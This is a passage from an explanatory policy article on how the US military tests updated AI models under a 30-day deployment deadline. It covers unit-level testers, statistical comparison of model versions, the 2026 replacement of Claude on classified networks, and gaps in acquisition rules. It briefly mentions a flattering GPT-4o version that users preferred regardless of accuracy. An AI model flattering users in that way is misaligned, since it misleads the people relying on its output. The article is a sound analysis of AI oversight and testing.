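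Thirty days may be enough for some updates. The period starts at public release, so testers could begin earlier if the company gave them the model in advance. Hegseth also asked for deliveries that make deployment possible within 30 days, which does not require every unit to switch. The frequency of releases is a bigger problem. If four suppliers each released a new model every three months, one would arrive about every 23 days, before the 30 days for the previous one had ended.

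### What a quick test can leave out

The National Academies recommend a short operational test before the military fields any substantive update to AI in a mission-critical or safety-critical system, especially one that can lead to lethal effects. Testers could run it in a realistic simulation, and the team should include people who tested the original version. The length of the test would depend on how much had changed, and later updates would usually need less testing than earlier ones. But the Academies found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and they quote an official from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, who in 2023 was still asking how much testing is enough for a system that learns.

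Part of this work can be done quickly. For Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse images and other intelligence, a contractor built tools that cut the time needed to evaluate a supplier's model from months to hours. The evaluations used test data that the supplier had not seen. The National Academies caution that such tools measure a model's accuracy in isolation and mainly suit image recognition. The tools do not show how the model affects the rest of the system.

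Suppose a new version labels images more accurately but takes 70 seconds per image, and a new image arrives every minute. The accuracy test would show an improvement, but by the end of an eight-hour shift the labels would be 80 minutes late, and a vehicle in the image could have driven away. Fast accuracy tests are still valuable because they leave most of the 30 days for trials with the whole system and its users.

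Simulation can also fail to show how users will react. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed an AI program for aerial dogfights that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on testing military AI, said at the report's launch that pilots often switched the program off when it tried the novel behaviours that had looked promising in simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

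This account is second-hand, gives no figures, and does not show that the manoeuvres were dangerous. A pilot may reject a manoeuvre because it is unfamiliar, and once the pilot has switched the program off, testers can't learn whether the manoeuvre would have worked. An uncrewed aircraft might be able to use it. But the trials show that users can reject software that has passed a simulated test. The short operational test should therefore include the people who will use the update, even if the rest of the test is simulated. Some of them should also try the update in real conditions, because pilots may tolerate more risk in a simulator, where they can't be hurt.

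### Testers in combat units

Shanahan suggested that in wartime, combat units do some of the update testing themselves. He asked whether an update always has to go back to a central test facility and answered, "Not in the heat of war." A unit might have someone who wears a special patch, like graduates of the Navy's Top Gun school, showing they are qualified to test AI.

The National Academies expect that many forward units will lack the fast connections that commercial systems use to retrain and test models, so they will need computers and trained people on site. At 1 megabit per second, a ship would need about 22 hours to download a 10-gigabyte model and more than 18 days to download a 200-gigabyte one, but only about 13 minutes to download 1,000 radar recordings of 100 kilobytes each. The navy could therefore store the model and older test cases aboard from the start, then send the ship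 a small set of new cases.

A qualified tester could check several things without much outside help, but each check has a limit.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run stored cases with known answers | Whether the new version works on the ship's computers as it did ashore | How it will handle a new enemy tactic |
| Run both versions on recent recordings | Where the two versions disagree | Which version is right, and errors they share |
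| Have the crew practise with it | Whether they understand its output and get it in time | Rare faults |
| Switch back to the old version | Whether a rollback works, and how long it takes | Whether other ships can still exchange data with it |

The hardest part of testing a new version on a ship is that the correct answers are unknown, but analysts on shore can help. Suppose the old and new versions classify 1,000 recent tracks as drones or not drones and disagree on 40. One version must be wrong in each of those cases, so the tester can send only those 40 recordings to analysts who have other intelligence. Some self-driving systems similarly reduce their data by recording mainly the moments when the software and the driver disagree.

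Even then, the result may be unclear. If the analysts find that the new version was right on 26 of the 40 tracks and the old one on 14, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 3.6, just below the usual threshold of 3.84. This is moderate evidence for the new version, but the commander might have to decide before the next patrol produces more.

#### When units use different versions

Letting each unit accept, postpone or retrain a model would split the test evidence between versions. Suppose 20 units each complete 50 independent trials without a failure. If they all use the same version, the combined 1,000 trials put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on its failure rate. If each unit has its own version, the upper bound for each version is about 6 percent. Testers would also have more combinations of versions to check, since five versions form ten pairs.

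The National Academies say that units would eventually have to send locally retrained models back to a central system. But combining several units' changes would create another version, which would need its own test.

A reasonable compromise would let unit testers reject an update or restore the old version, but install only versions that a central team had approved. Units would then retrain models locally only in an emergency. The compromise would keep most of the benefit of Shanahan's idea, because a tester on the spot could still stop a bad update within minutes. The testers should also report to a test organisation outside the unit. Otherwise, a commander who badly wanted the new version could pressure them to accept it.

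The unit would need to store clean copies of its old model and test cases where an attacker could not alter them. The DOT&E official who spoke to the National Academies suggested a larger precaution, a wartime reserve of training data that engineers could use to rebuild models after an attack.

### The change of models in 2026

The best-known military use of a language model came during the US campaign against Iran. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

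These figures measure speed, not how many suggestions were wrong or how often staff caught the mistakes. In the most recent public accuracy figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the campaign and measure object recognition, so they are not evidence about Claude. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 50 people shared that work equally, each would have three minutes to check a target.

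By the time of the contract dispute, Claude was the only AI model available on the department's classified systems, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court.

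Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that a model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if a user broke the supplier's terms. He described this as a theoretical possibility and did not name the company whose contracts he had reviewed. Any rented model carries this risk, because a supplier could also go bankrupt or withdraw an old version.

In May 2026 the department opened its classified networks to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and Michael expected the rest to follow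 by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quoted him as saying the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If so, Maven probably changed models within about five months of the break with Anthropic.

#### What is known about the tests

Little is publicly known about how the department tested the replacements for classified work. In the remarks Vincent reports, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no error rates and did not describe a comparison on the same tasks. The department may have such results in classified form. An official in charge of a change has an incentive to repeat favourable comments, and users can prefer a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, as OpenAI found with the flattering version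 of GPT-4o.

More is known about unclassified work, though not much. The department approved ChatGPT for it after months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A security test can show whether secrets might leak or an attacker might get in, but not whether staff will write better plans or notice more of the model's mistakes.

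Changing suppliers is a bigger step than installing the same supplier's next version. Staff may have worded their instructions to suit Claude and learned where it tended to go wrong. A replacement could be better on average and still fail at many tasks that Claude handled correctly, which are called negative flips. The department also lacked the usual protection of keeping the old version ready, because it was trying to stop using Anthropic's models altogether.

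Having several suppliers can make up for this. Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. He is right, but a second model is a useful fallback only if testers have tried it on the same task and staff have practised with it.

The department could have made a fair comparison while it still had Claude. Testers could have given the old and new models the same past intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts to judge the answers with the models' names removed. For some targets, later images or reports would have shown which answer was right. The new models could also have run in shadow mode for a few weeks.

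Testing will become harder if the Pentagon carries out its plan to let companies train models on classified data. At present the models can read such data but do not learn from it. The Pentagon intends to try the approach first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Company staff would rarely see the classified data, so military testers would have to find many of the faults. Each new public model might also need training on classified data and another test before it could replace the military version of its predecessor.

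### Is a fixed deadline worth the risk?

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that forces should send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He accepts that this carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model does what the people responsible for it intend. Under the strategy, officials are to measure how quickly they deploy AI, as well as how much people use it and how it affects their missions.

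But delay does far more harm when an enemy is exploiting a weakness in the current model than when that model works adequately. A single deadline makes no allowance for this difference, or for the difference between a model that drafts letters and one that suggests targets.

Most staff may not be held back by the model's age, either. One official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, which a newer model would not fix. GenAI.mil could not read the official's e-mail, and users could not build their own agents on it.

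The War on the Rocks article agrees with the Pentagon that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but argues that the Pentagon now lacks the people and equipment to evaluate what it adopts. Its Responsible AI Office has lost staff, and DOT&E is much smaller than it was. The Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. Like Schmidt and Guertin, the article warns that cutting tests short could slow adoption by making operators distrust the models.

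The strength of this evidence varies. The article cites a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That rate is alarming for a model answering from memory, but the benchmark does not measure how often a model misreads a report that an analyst has given it. Outsiders also can't verify the claim that no part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to evaluate these models. But the department did miss its own July deadline for showing initial results from its priority AI projects, which suggests that removing rules has not been enough to speed up the work.

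Security approval also slows replacement. A single authorisation to run on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, four to six successors could appear before the first model is approved. Congress has legally allowed continuous authorisation, in which officials keep checking a system instead of approving it once. This would save far more time than cutting a two-week trial with users.

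### What the acquisition rules tell a programme to do

A programme office that wants to update its AI carefully also needs clear instructions. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's software acquisition route provides them. They followed a hypothetical programme through the planning stage and checked what instructions the rules and guidance gave the office. The programme's system would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, often with poor communications links. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary flight-planning software.

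Guidance on five subjects was rated as explicit, partial or absent. Only testing had explicit guidance, because the Chief Digital and AI Office had published advice that the main rules lacked. Guidance was partial on security and traceability, data, management after fielding, and human oversight. The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight-planning software.

Two of the gaps in the rules directly affect updates. The rules do not clearly specify how much drift or what kind of change should lead to retraining or a new authorisation, so an office may treat a very different model as a routine update. They also do not require a record that links each release to its data, weights, software and settings. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell whether faulty code or corrupted training data caused a targeting mistake, and engineers might not know which earlier version was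 safe to restore.

The study examines policy rather than what real programmes did, and only one person assigned the ratings. Lugo and Davis acknowledge both limits. Their list of documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which would apply to much of their hypothetical system. Including it might have improved the rating for management after fielding, because the manual requires a programme to set triggers for new testing. However, it does not specify what those triggers should be, so most of the gap would remain.

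Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch for AI within the software route, with plans that state when to retrain a model, roll it back or seek a new authorisation. For a language model that helps choose targets, a plan could require a new operational test whenever the supplier changes, or whenever the new version gives different answers from the old one on more than a set share of stored cases. It could allow smaller updates after a day of automated tests. An office with such a plan could meet the 30-day deadline for many updates and would have a stated reason for missing it on the others.
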